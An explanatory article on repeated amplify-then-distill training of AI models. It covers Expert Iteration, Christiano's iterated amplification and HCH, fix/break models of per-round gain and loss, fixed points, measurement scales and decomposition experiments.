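# When repeated amplification and distillation compounds, converges or degrades

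## What is an amplify-then-distill loop?

An amplify-then-distill loop is a method of training an AI model on improved versions of its own work. The model first works on a set of problems with extra help, such as more attempts, more time or a checker. Training then teaches it to produce the better results without the help. The improved model gets the help again, does better still, and is trained on those results. The idea arose independently around 2017 in Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that learned board games this way, and in the work of Paul Christiano, who proposed it as a route to safe AI. Most recent work applies it to language models, which generate text one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time.

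Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a simple version of the loop on PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. One of their datasets was MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems for training, each with a known final answer. The model wrote many different solutions to each problem, and a program discarded those whose final answer didn't match the known one. The researchers then trained the model on the remaining solutions, which made it more likely to produce solutions of that kind on the first attempt. They then repeated the process, using the new model to generate fresh solutions, checking them the same way and training again.

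In their recipe, each training run started from the original model, not the previous round's model. The improved model wrote the next batch of solutions and the original model learned from them, so only the data passed from round to round. Other loops keep training the latest model, so its faults pass on directly as well as through the data.

### The parts of a round

Amplification is any procedure that improves a model's performance by using more computation or adding tools, information or copies of the model, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For PaLM 2, amplification meant sampling many solutions and checking them. Distillation trains a model to produce directly what the amplified system produced. A round is one amplification followed by one distillation.

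The student is the model acting alone, before amplification or after distillation. The amplified student is the same model with extra help, and it serves as the teacher for the next round. In the older use of "distillation", a smaller model learned from a larger one. Here the teacher and student can have the same weights, so anything the teacher does better has to come from the extra help.

The amplification gain is how much better the amplified student performs than the student alone. The distillation loss is how far the newly trained student falls short of its teacher, the amplified student. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports both for 749 software-engineering tasks. The model alone solved 5.3% of them. With a record of earlier experience on the same task, it solved 76.4%, a gain of about 71 percentage points. After training to do without the record, it solved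 51.4%, a loss of 25 points. Ordinary training on the recorded attempts produced a model that solved only 8.0%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the distillation method, and a useful amplifier doesn't guarantee that the new student will be much better than the old one.

The last part is the verifier, which judges candidate outputs. An external verifier, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or the answer key to MATH, does not depend on the student. An internal verifier is the student itself. What researchers call self-improvement can use either kind. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the process repeat and run without continuous human supervision, and allow separate verifiers and even separate teacher models.

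An external verifier can still make mistakes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked verifiers by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that run a program, trained judges, and finally the model's own confidence. They noticed that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order, though they don't present this as a measured law. Even checking solutions against an answer key misses some errors, because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning. The training recipe in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) therefore keeps a solution only if its reasoning also passes an automatic check. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains that the problem is general, because the loop trains on the verifier's verdicts rather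 than the truth and so removes only the errors that the verifier can detect.

### Where the extra performance comes from

In search with known rules, a program tries out possible moves and replies, using the model to decide which lines to follow and how promising the resulting positions are. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves this way. The rules and the final result of each game come from outside the model.

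A second method splits a question into subquestions and combines the answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person divides the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and copies of the model take one piece each. The person's choice of pieces adds information from outside the model, whereas if the model splits the question itself, the method adds only computation.

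Sampling with selection draws many answers and keeps the good ones. An answer key or a proof checker adds outside information, but only a verdict on each sample. Choosing the answer that most samples agree on adds no outside information.

A model revising an earlier answer gets new information from outside if it reads the report of a failed test before repairing a program, but not if it only rereads its own draft. Chen and colleagues found that almost every new system of this type ties its revisions to some external signal, after earlier work had shown that unaided self-correction of reasoning mostly fails and can make answers worse.

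Some loops give the model extra information only during training. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a reference solution along with the problem. The student attempts the problem, and at each token of the attempt, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that the teacher's only advantage is its access to the solution, which comes from outside the model. *STaR* (2022) used an earlier form of this method. When the model failed a problem, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

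Some amplifiers also add almost nothing except computation. *AgentArk* (2026) starts from a debate among several model agents and trains a single model to reason as the group did. In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by running some of a model's layers (its successive stages of processing) twice. They needed outside information, a set of questions with known answers, only to choose which layers to repeat.

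A model can gain from computation alone. Someone who works out 37 × 48 on paper learns no new fact about the world but gets an answer they couldn't have given at a glance, and with enough practice they may be able to. But computation without an outside check can't reliably correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, because every sample, copy and revision is likely to repeat it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows this contrast in small experiments where the task was to recover the hidden mechanism behind some data. Loops that trained on their own output stayed self-consistent but hardly improved on external tests, while loops with an independent verifier recovered the mechanism.

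### Why anyone repeats the loop

Amplification works without any training, so a developer could keep using it for every answer, but each answer would then take more computation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 steps of search for every move, according to Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), and a debate among several agents uses several models' worth of computation for every question.

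Each further amplification multiplies the number of calls needed to answer a question. If an amplified student calls the student ten times per question, amplifying that system in the same way raises the number to a hundred, and a third amplification raises it to a thousand. Distilling after each round prevents this growth, because one call to the new student approximates ten calls to the old one, and the next amplification again takes only ten calls. The developer does the extra computation once, during training, instead of for every question. In the toy tasks of *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers.

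A better student also gets more out of the same help. If the student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 32 samples is about 3%, so the problem will probably supply no training data. If training on easier problems raises the rate to one in 20, the chance rises to about 80%, and the problem starts to supply training data. In Christiano's account of AlphaGo Zero, the search grows stronger as the model improves, and the model "chases this moving target".

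The loop comes up in discussions of whether AI systems could improve their successors because each student helps to train the next. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that repeated rounds could greatly improve language models and would arguably count as recursive self-improvement, but that the process might plateau quickly or need ever larger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves that term for something broader, an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. The company says no such system exists yet.

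### Compounding, convergence and degradation

Picture a graph with the number of rounds along the bottom and the student's performance up the side.

A loop compounds when each round's progress sustains or enlarges the next round's gain, so performance rises in a straight line or ever more steeply. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a method for training agents that operate websites, relies on this kind of cycle, in which a better agent completes harder tasks, those tasks yield richer skills, and training on those skills improves the agent. A test with a maximum score of 100% can hide compounding, because scores eventually level off as they approach the limit.

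If the loop converges, the gains from each round shrink until performance levels off. That level may be superhuman or mediocre. Convergence also occurs without any training. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that texts a model revises repeatedly settle into a region where further revision changes only the surface wording. This doesn't show that the settled texts are good. A long run can compound at first and converge later, and the early rounds may look the same whether or not a plateau lies ahead.

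Degradation is a fall in performance, reliability or variety over successive rounds. The measured score may rise and then fall, or fall from the start. It can also stay level while something unmeasured gets worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how, when models retrain on their own output, common patterns take up more and more of the data, rare ones fade, and the outputs grow more alike, sometimes after only a few rounds. An average score may not show this for a while because common cases dominate it.

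The same method can produce quite different patterns of improvement. Fan and colleagues rebuilt their teacher from the newest student in every round and stopped when they could no longer find a teacher that beat the student, or after ten rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small model went from 42.3% to 78.1% in the first round and finished at 79.6%. On a set of logic problems, the same model slipped from 42.5% to 42.1% in the first round, but later rounds brought it to 56.2%. A larger model, whose teacher was also instructed to reason briefly, rose from 89.5% to 95.1% on GSM8K and then dropped to 93.2%. All these tests cut the model's reasoning off at 400 tokens, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to be concise. Scores from only the first and last rounds are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but they do show that the first round can be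 a poor guide to the last.

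## How do gain and loss per round determine the outcome?

In every round, the student's performance changes by the amplification gain minus the distillation loss. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, for instance, a gain of 71 points and a loss of 25 left the student about 46 points better.

This equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. The gain and the loss both compare a student with the same amplified student, so subtracting the loss from the gain cancels the amplified student's score and leaves the change from the old student to the new one. This holds only if all three scores come from the same test.

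Experiments can show how the gain and the loss change as the student improves. The gain tends to shrink because a better student leaves fewer errors for the help to correct, but a better student may also use the help more effectively, which tends to increase the gain. The loss may grow if the amplified student starts to rely on long calculations that the student can't reproduce in one go. The long-run outcome depends on which of these effects is strongest.

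Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and described the pace of their loop in terms of gain and loss per round. They call the student the "apprentice" and the amplified student the "expert". The gap between them limits how much the new apprentice can gain in a round, and the quality of imitation determines how much of that gap it closes. If the expert is 10 points ahead and imitation loses 4 of them, the apprentice gains 6. The limit applies to one round only, because the improved apprentice then helps to build a stronger expert.

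The cap is a good rule of thumb, though a student can occasionally match or beat its teacher, for instance if training on many of the teacher's decisions averages out some of its mistakes. In Anthony and colleagues' experiments with the board game Hex, one network won slightly more than half its games against the search program it had learned to imitate. They also advised choosing the expert and the apprentice together, since either choice can affect both the gap and the quality of imitation. A more powerful search that adds 10 points to the gain does not make the next student any stronger if it also adds 10 points to the loss.

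### A round as a map

Write c(n) for the student's performance after n rounds. If the gain g and the loss l depend only on the student's current performance, one rule generates the whole sequence:

c(n+1) = F(c(n)), where F(c) = c + g(c) − l(c)

Mathematicians call this kind of rule a map. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also uses a map to model a much wider feedback loop, in which AI systems help develop their successors. A single function represents the net improvement from each cycle of the loop.

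The map simplifies by describing the student with one number. Two students with the same score can differ in how varied their answers are, and the one with more varied answers may gain more from extra samples. The map also assumes that every round uses the same procedure. If a developer brings in harder problems or increases the amount of search partway through the loop, F changes, and the earlier rounds no longer predict the loop's outcome.

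At a fixed point, F(c) = c, so the gain equals the loss and another round changes nothing. A loop can stall there while amplification still adds 20 points, if distillation loses those 20 points every round. It can also stall because amplification no longer adds anything. Better distillation would restart progress only in the first case. The student's scores look identical in both cases, so a developer has to measure the amplified student as well to tell them apart.

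Whether a loop moves towards a fixed point or away from it depends on the slope of F there, which is how much the next score changes per unit change in the current one. Suppose the student is 0.10 below the fixed point. With a slope of 0.6, the distance shrinks to 0.06 after one round and 0.036 after two. With a slope of 1.1, it grows to 0.11 and then 0.121. A negative slope moves the student to the other side of the fixed point each round, closer if the slope is −0.5 and further away if it is −1.5. The fixed point is therefore stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range. At exactly 1 or −1, the slope alone doesn't determine stability. This test applies only near the fixed point, so a student that starts far away may end up somewhere else.

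If the loss is the same in every round, the slope is the number of points the amplified student, which acts as the teacher, gains for each point the student gains. When the slope is below one, the gap between student and teacher narrows and the net gain shrinks, while a slope above one makes both grow.

### Constant net gain

A loop that adds two points every round rises in a straight line, from 50 to 52 to 54. It has no fixed point, and on a test with a maximum of 100% it must stop rising within 25 rounds. A loop that loses two points every round also falls in a straight line.

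*A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (Song and Zhu, 2026) treats linear improvement as a borderline case. In its model of a language model training on its own data, capability changes in proportion to a gap: the quality of the data the model can produce with help, minus the quality of its unaided output. Improvement is linear only if this gap stays constant, which requires both qualities to rise at the same rate. That would be a coincidence unless something in the procedure enforces it, so linear improvement over the first few rounds is weak evidence that later improvement will also be linear.

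### Shrinking net gain: the fix/break model

The shrinking case is easiest to follow with a model that counts right and wrong answers. Suppose the help corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b, the "fix rate" and "break rate", as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call them in *Beyond Self-Consistency*. If the student's accuracy is c, the amplified student's accuracy is

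c(1 − b) + (1 − c)f

Suppose a model answers a fraction c of questions correctly, and amplification fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Accuracy after amplification is then c(1 − b) + f(1 − c), where the first term is the right answers that survive and the second is the wrong answers that get fixed. The amplification gain is f(1 − c) − bc, which falls as c rises because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

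Suppose f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and assume for now that distillation loses nothing. The student starts with 50 of 100 problems right. The help fixes 15 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 5 of the 50 right ones, so the next student gets 60. In the second round the help fixes 12 and spoils 6, which gives 66. The third round adds only 3.6 more. The score levels off at 75, where the help fixes 7.5 of the 25 wrong answers and spoils 7.5 of the 75 right ones.

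In general, the limit is f/(f + b). The slope of the map is 1 − f − b, here 0.6, so each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to the limit. The starting accuracy does not affect the limit. A student that began at 90% would drop to 84% in the first round, because out of 100 questions the help would spoil nine right answers and fix three wrong ones. Its accuracy would then keep falling towards 75%. If the help never spoils a right answer, b is zero and the limit is 100%.

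If distillation loses L in accuracy every round, the map becomes c(n+1) = 0.3 + 0.6c(n) − L, and the limit falls to 0.75 − 2.5L. A loss of two points per round lowers the final accuracy by five points, from 75% to 70%. The final drop is larger than the loss per round because 60% of each round's shortfall carries over to the next, and 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. With L = 0.1, the limit is 0.50. A student that starts at 50% makes no progress, because distillation loses the ten points that the help adds in each round.

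The multiplier is 1/(f + b), so a loop is more sensitive to distillation loss when f and b are small. Suppose f = 0.03 and b = 0.01. Without distillation loss, the limit is still 75%, but the loop takes longer to reach it. At 50%, the gain is now only one point per round. A loss of two points per round, which lowered the first loop's limit by five points, would therefore make this one fall towards 25%.

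The model assumes that the loss and the two rates, f and b, stay constant. Experiments support this assumption about the rates for repeated correction without training. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models the same question, showing them their previous answer each time. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured curves across eight models and eight datasets. In one model, Llama 3 8B, the rates hardly changed from round to round. When the researchers set its initial accuracy to different values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy settled at the same level every time.

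But those experiments didn't change any weights. Training does, and the new model may be better at spotting errors or less likely to correct its own, so both rates can change. The averages also depend on the mix of problems. If the loop fixes the easy errors first, the remaining errors are harder and the average fix rate falls. Some may be impossible to correct, in which case accuracy stays below 100% even if the help never makes a correct answer wrong.

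A loop's gain can also shrink while the amplified student keeps improving. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied models that scored several of their own answers, picked one and trained on it. They assumed that both picked and ordinary answers improve because of the gap between them, and that ordinary answers improve faster. Under these assumptions, the gap narrows exponentially and the student levels off.

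The two models use the same arithmetic. In the fix/break example, the teacher gains 0.6 points for every point the student gains, so each point of student progress closes the gap by 0.4 points. The student must gain 25 points to close the initial ten-point gap. If the teacher didn't improve, the student would gain only ten points. A teacher that improves with the student can therefore more than double the student's total progress, but the loop can still plateau.

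Sun and colleagues found that the curves did follow the exponential shape on several models. But they measured capability by how much probability a model gives to its answers, and a model can raise that by growing more confident in wrong ones. The curves are therefore better evidence that the driving gap shrinks than that the answers end up correct.

### Growing net gain

For the opposite case, take an open-ended performance scale with no maximum and the map

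c(n+1) = 1.1c(n) − 0.05

This is also only an illustration. Help improves the student's performance by 10%, and distillation then reduces it by 0.05, whatever the student's level. At 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.05, so 0.5 is a fixed point. It is unstable because the slope, 1.1, is greater than 1.

A student that starts at 0.6 gains 0.06 and loses 0.05 in the first round, which takes it to 0.61. It reaches 0.621 and 0.633 in the next two rounds, and about 0.76 after ten. A student that starts at 0.4 gains only 0.04 and loses 0.05, so it falls to 0.39, then 0.379, and about 0.24 after ten rounds. Both students had the same help and training procedure, and their changes in the first round differed by only 0.02. The closer a student starts to 0.5, the longer it takes to tell from noisy test results whether it is improving or declining.

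In this model, reducing the loss from distillation lowers the level above which the student improves, whereas in the fix/break model it raises the level at which the loop settles. Cutting the loss from 0.05 to 0.03 moves the unstable point from 0.5 to 0.3, so the student at 0.4 begins to improve instead of declining.

Song and Zhu also find that a model collapses below a threshold and improves at an accelerating rate above it, whenever the quality of the data made with help rises faster than the quality of the model's own output. They looked for signs of this on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using five models of increasing size. Each model wrote up to 21 answers per problem and then selected one, and they compared its choices with a majority vote over the same answers. The gap between the selections and the vote narrowed as the models grew, but even the largest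 model did not beat the vote. Because the experiment compares separate models with no training rounds between them, it gives evidence about the condition for a growing gain but does not show a training loop that meets it.

A real loop could also pass from one regime to another. Its gain might grow while the student is learning to use the help and shrink once few errors remain, which would give an unstable point low on the scale and a stable one higher up. Ord similarly notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, because a limiting effect that is negligible at first comes to dominate.

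### Why the verdict depends on the scale

"Growing" and "shrinking" compare the size of one gain with the size of another, and that comparison depends on the units. Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and other games, are a clear example. A difference of 400 points means that the stronger player has odds of ten to one, leaving draws aside. Suppose a game-playing loop adds 100 Elo points per round:

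| Round | Elo rating | Odds of beating the original student | Chance of beating the original student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 1,300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 1,400 | 10.0 to 1 | 91% |

The rating rises by the same amount each round, and the odds of beating the original grow exponentially, but the chance of beating it rises by less each time. Someone who tested every student only against the original would wrongly conclude that each round was improving the student less.

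The length of task that a model can complete raises the same difficulty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) considers a task of many steps, where the model gets each step right with probability p and a single error makes the whole task fail. The model then has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Suppose a loop halves the error rate in each round, so that accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 5 points to 2.5 and then 1.25, but the length of task that the model completes half the time roughly doubles every round, from 6.6 steps to 13.5, 27.4 and 55.1.

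The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier errors made the models more likely to err again. Seeing earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. The relationship between accuracy per step and the length of task a model can complete therefore has to be measured.

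Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. A rescaling that keeps the order of scores doesn't change which of two students scores higher, whether a score rises, or which points are fixed. A smooth rescaling also leaves the result of the stability test unchanged, because it acts like a change of units close to a fixed point. If a distance there shrinks by 40% per round on one scale, it shrinks by 40% on the other. The fix/break loop that levels off at 75% accuracy also levels off on any scale that gives 75% a finite value.

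Whether a loop converges depends on the choice of measure only when its accuracy per step approaches 100%. If the loop keeps halving its error rate, accuracy converges while the length of task it can complete grows without limit. If accuracy stalls at 99% per step, task length also stalls, at about 69 steps for a 50% chance of success. The two measures then differ only in how they show progress before the plateau.

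One remedy is to fix the scale in advance. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity (2025)* defines a single capability scale based on how much a model reduces its prediction error on a fixed set of tasks. Changing the scale's unit or zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change conclusions about growth, but taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line. Fixing the scale prevents anyone from picking the most flattering one afterwards, but equal steps on it may still not be equally hard or equally valuable.

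Even a scale in familiar units can be uneven. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates models by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A loop could therefore raise a model's time horizon quickly over the first range and slowly over the second, even if the model's underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

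The speed of improvement also depends on how long each round takes. A loop that gains the same amount in every round speeds up in calendar time if the rounds get shorter, and slows down if harder problems make them longer. Ord calls the time per round the "generation time" and shows that it limits even the fastest growth. However fast the gains increase, a finite number of rounds can produce only a finite improvement. Improvement could become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fitted in before it, which is impossible as long as each round takes some minimum time.

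## Where would the loop end if distillation lost nothing?

If training copied the amplified student perfectly in every round, the loop would stop only where amplification could not improve the student further. Christiano studied this idealised case in 2016 to learn how far a developer could improve a weak but trustworthy system by amplifying it repeatedly.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano treats the student as a policy, a rule that gives an output for every input. To amplify a policy A, he gives a person a question, a time limit and as many copies of A as they want to consult. The person's answer is the output of the amplified policy, A⁺. In his example, A can't compare how well salt and sugar dissolve in water, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. A person who asks for the two figures separately can work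 out that sugar is more than five times as soluble. Christiano suggests giving the person a day to improve on a policy that answers in a second.

A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplification of the one before it. "No better than" allows for distillation loss, since each student may fall short of its teacher. Every policy in the chain must also stay within a compute limit, for instance by fitting into a neural network of a certain size. The chain can start from a policy that outputs nothing, in which case the first amplification is the person working alone.

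If distillation loses nothing, each policy in the chain equals the amplification of the one before it. An exact copy isn't always best, because a slightly worse policy may amplify better, for example if it knows less but explains its answers in a way that the person can build on.

An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never gives a result as good as any policy in the upper group. If some policy is out of reach, an obstruction exists, with the reachable policies in the lower group and the rest in the upper. The fix/break loop that levels off at 75% has an obstruction there, because help raises a student at 74% only to 74.4%, and no student below 75% ever reaches 75%.

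### The fixed point of endless amplification

Let H stand for everything the person contributes, including any tools other than the student. The first amplified policy uses only H. The second uses H and copies of the first, so it also consists only of H. The same substitution works for every later policy. After any number of rounds, the policy is equivalent to some arrangement of copies of the person, each working within the time limit and passing messages to the others.

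Christiano argues that under "simple ergodicity assumptions" this sequence of policies converges to a fixed point, which he calls Ω. Ergodicity means, roughly, that the influence of the starting point fades, as the original order of a deck of cards stops mattering after enough shuffles. He doesn't spell out the assumptions, so this is only a sketch of a proof. If the proof holds, Ω depends only on the person and the procedure, not on the first student or on training. Distillation reduces the computation needed to run each level, but a large enough crowd of people following the same procedure could have produced the same answers without it.

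The argument applies only to amplification of this kind. If the help brings in new facts every round, such as experimental results, the later policies no longer consist of H alone.

Ω closely resembles HCH, which Christiano describes in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Suppose a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an endless tree. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the abbreviation contains itself.

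A circular definition like this one can have many solutions. Suppose Hugh always forwards his question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply. Any set of answers then satisfies the definition, and a loop that began with wrong answers would keep them forever. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader raised a more worrying possibility, an answer so persuasive that everyone who receives it passes it on. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique solution unless the chains of questions end, and said ruling out a bad solution would take extra work. One remedy is for Hugh to pass on only questions simpler than the one he received. Every branch then ends at a question someone can answer alone, and only one solution remains.

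### What no number of rounds can reach

Christiano constructed a simple case in which even endless amplification fails. In it, a person's brain contains a random function f that assigns a zero or one to every possible string of zeros and ones, as if by a separate coin toss for each. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, one digit per second.

If the time limit is three seconds, the person can give the value of f for strings of one, two or three digits, 14 strings in all. Copies of the person can combine those 14 values however they like, but the value for 1011 came from a separate coin toss, so the 14 values don't help predict it. No policy in the chain can do better than guess. With four seconds, the same person could give the value for 1011 directly, but would be unable to do so for strings of five digits.

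How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is a set of meaningless random digits, losing it does no harm. If f holds the person's deeper values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because a policy can much more quickly learn simpler wishes, such as avoiding disasters and keeping people in control. The loss is more serious if f holds knowledge about how to act effectively, because a policy without it could lose out to rivals trained another way.

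In the random function example, the missing information provably cannot be obtained. Christiano's second example is harder to judge. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for one day, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing that could happen to this person in a day would make them understand general relativity. If so, the tree of copies has to get each sentence of the book right without any copy understanding the subject.

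Christiano is fairly hopeful about such cases. He guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person works for one day and can ask the level below ten questions, was in the right range to go from no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and takes 3 million person-years of work. The guess assumes that people can pass each other references to large bodies of work as well as short messages. The reader who had asked him about this tree was doubtful, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano said that most people were less optimistic than he was.

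### Does complex thought decompose?

The height of the fixed point depends on whether people can split hard thinking into pieces that someone can do without knowing the whole. Mathematical proof is the best evidence that they can, since it reduces hard problems to long sequences of simple steps. Organisations also achieve things that no member could manage alone. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out that copies of a model have advantages over employees, because the copies have no conflicting interests and can work one after another. Even very inefficient collaboration can help, since ten copies that together do only 10% better than one can still teach the next student something.

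Critics reply that a person who follows instructions without understanding them adds only labour. If a billion people who know only algebra produce a new method in advanced calculus, the understanding must lie in the procedure, which someone had to design. Experience in engineering firms also suggests that people notice some solutions because they hold much of the project in their heads. The easiest way to deal with a fault in a laser may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer never needed the feature. Markets and production lines do split work well, but a general method has to split every part of a problem, and one part that can't be split may spoil the result.

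Some failures of real organisations come from rivalry and self-interest, which copies with a shared goal would mostly avoid. Other failures would remain. Even colleagues who trust each other find it hard to tell how much work a request will create for someone else. A very large tree also produces many arguments, and the most convincing ones get furthest up it, whether or not they are right.

In 2018, the research organisation Ought tested decomposition on people. In the experiment, described in *Solving math problems by relay*, each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant remembered needing the full ten minutes to read a ten-page document, but made good progress when the notes contained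 a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser later wrote that the experiment settled little, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulty.

Ought (2020) then asked people to judge arguments in pieces. An expert read a film review and wrote a true or false claim about it, backed by subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated whether it held, and the claim passed only if every step did. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings for combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after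 seeing the data, and other settings lowered the accuracy to 55%. Judges often failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Sometimes the evidence against a claim was spread across a whole 5,000-character review, and no 200-character quotation could convey it.

Neither experiment is strong evidence about a fixed point that might lie many levels further up, but they do make it implausible that ordinary people can split any problem after a short briefing. Splitting problems is also hard for language models. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model divides a long task into subtasks and calls copies of itself to do them. Its first split had a large effect on the result, although the model often recovered from a bad one. Showing it examples of good splits helped a great deal, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

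### Climbing the chain in toy tasks

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei avoided this problem by choosing tasks that they already knew how to split. In place of a person, they used a hand-written program. They gave the student five kinds of question:

- where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same reshuffle
- the value of a variable defined by a series of assignments
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern
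- the shortest distance between two points in a network
- the label attached to a group of connected points

The reshuffle shows how the student's range grows. The program can look up where one reshuffle sends an item. To find where an item lands after 14 reshuffles, it calls the student once to find the item's position after 7, then again to find where 7 more would send it. For 15, it adds one lookup. So if the student can handle up to 7 reshuffles, the amplified student can handle up to 15, and the next two rounds extend the range to 31 and 63.

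Training ran continuously instead of in separate rounds. A second network learned to imitate how the program split questions, and that network and copies of the student together produced the answers the student trained on. At every level of difficulty, the student was somewhat less accurate than the amplified student, as expected of an imitator. The amplified student was slightly less accurate at each level than the student was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the lower level to produce one correct answer of its own.

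The student learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the splitting program per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples. That difference would matter a great deal if people had to supply the data. Each answer took three to ten calls to the student and the splitter, but the student trained on each answer about ten times, so computation per question only doubled.

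These results show that a student can learn to answer a long chain of questions without an answer key, even with imperfect distillation, if it has a correct way to split each question and can look up the basic facts. They don't show how far such a chain can go in general. The splitting rules were correct, so the fixed point of each task was the right answer by construction. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they did. They also chose a mix of training questions that covered every subquestion the splitter would ask. For a realistic task, the designer would have to construct such a mix.

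### Distilling a chain of refinements

Wu and colleagues removed both the person and the splitting. For amplification, they show a language model its own previous solution, including the reasoning, and ask it to solve the problem again. They don't tell the model whether the earlier attempt was right or ask it to make corrections. They repeat this step without using an answer key, producing a chain of attempts in which each depends only on the one before.

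Wu and colleagues train two short steps rather than running a long chain and training the model to produce its last attempt directly. Long chains take a lot of compute, and their later solutions may differ too much from anything the student would write for the teacher's guidance to be reliable. In both steps, the teacher's weights stay fixed at those of the original model, and the teacher reads solutions written by the current student.

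The first target trains the student to answer. The student sees only the question, and training moves its predictions towards those of a teacher that has also seen the student's first attempt. The second target trains the student to refine, so the student sees the question and its first attempt, while the teacher sees the second attempt instead of the first. The student thus learns to answer as if it had already refined its answer once, and to refine as if it had refined once more.

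To see what this does over many updates, suppose that every update copies the teacher exactly. After one update, the student's first attempt is as good as the original model's second, and a single refinement does the work of two. After n updates, the first attempt already includes n of the original refinements, and each new refinement is worth n + 1 of them. The student's k-th attempt consists of a first attempt and k − 1 refinements, so it includes

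n + (n + 1)(k − 1) = (n + 1)k − 1

original refinements. It therefore matches the original model's (n + 1)k-th attempt, which is the theorem that Wu and colleagues prove. "Matches" means that the two have the same probability of producing any given solution.

| Exact updates | Student's first attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original 1st | original 2nd | original 3rd |
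| 1 | original 2nd | original 4th | original 6th |
| 3 | original 4th | original 8th | original 12th |
| 9 | original 10th | original 20th | original 30th |

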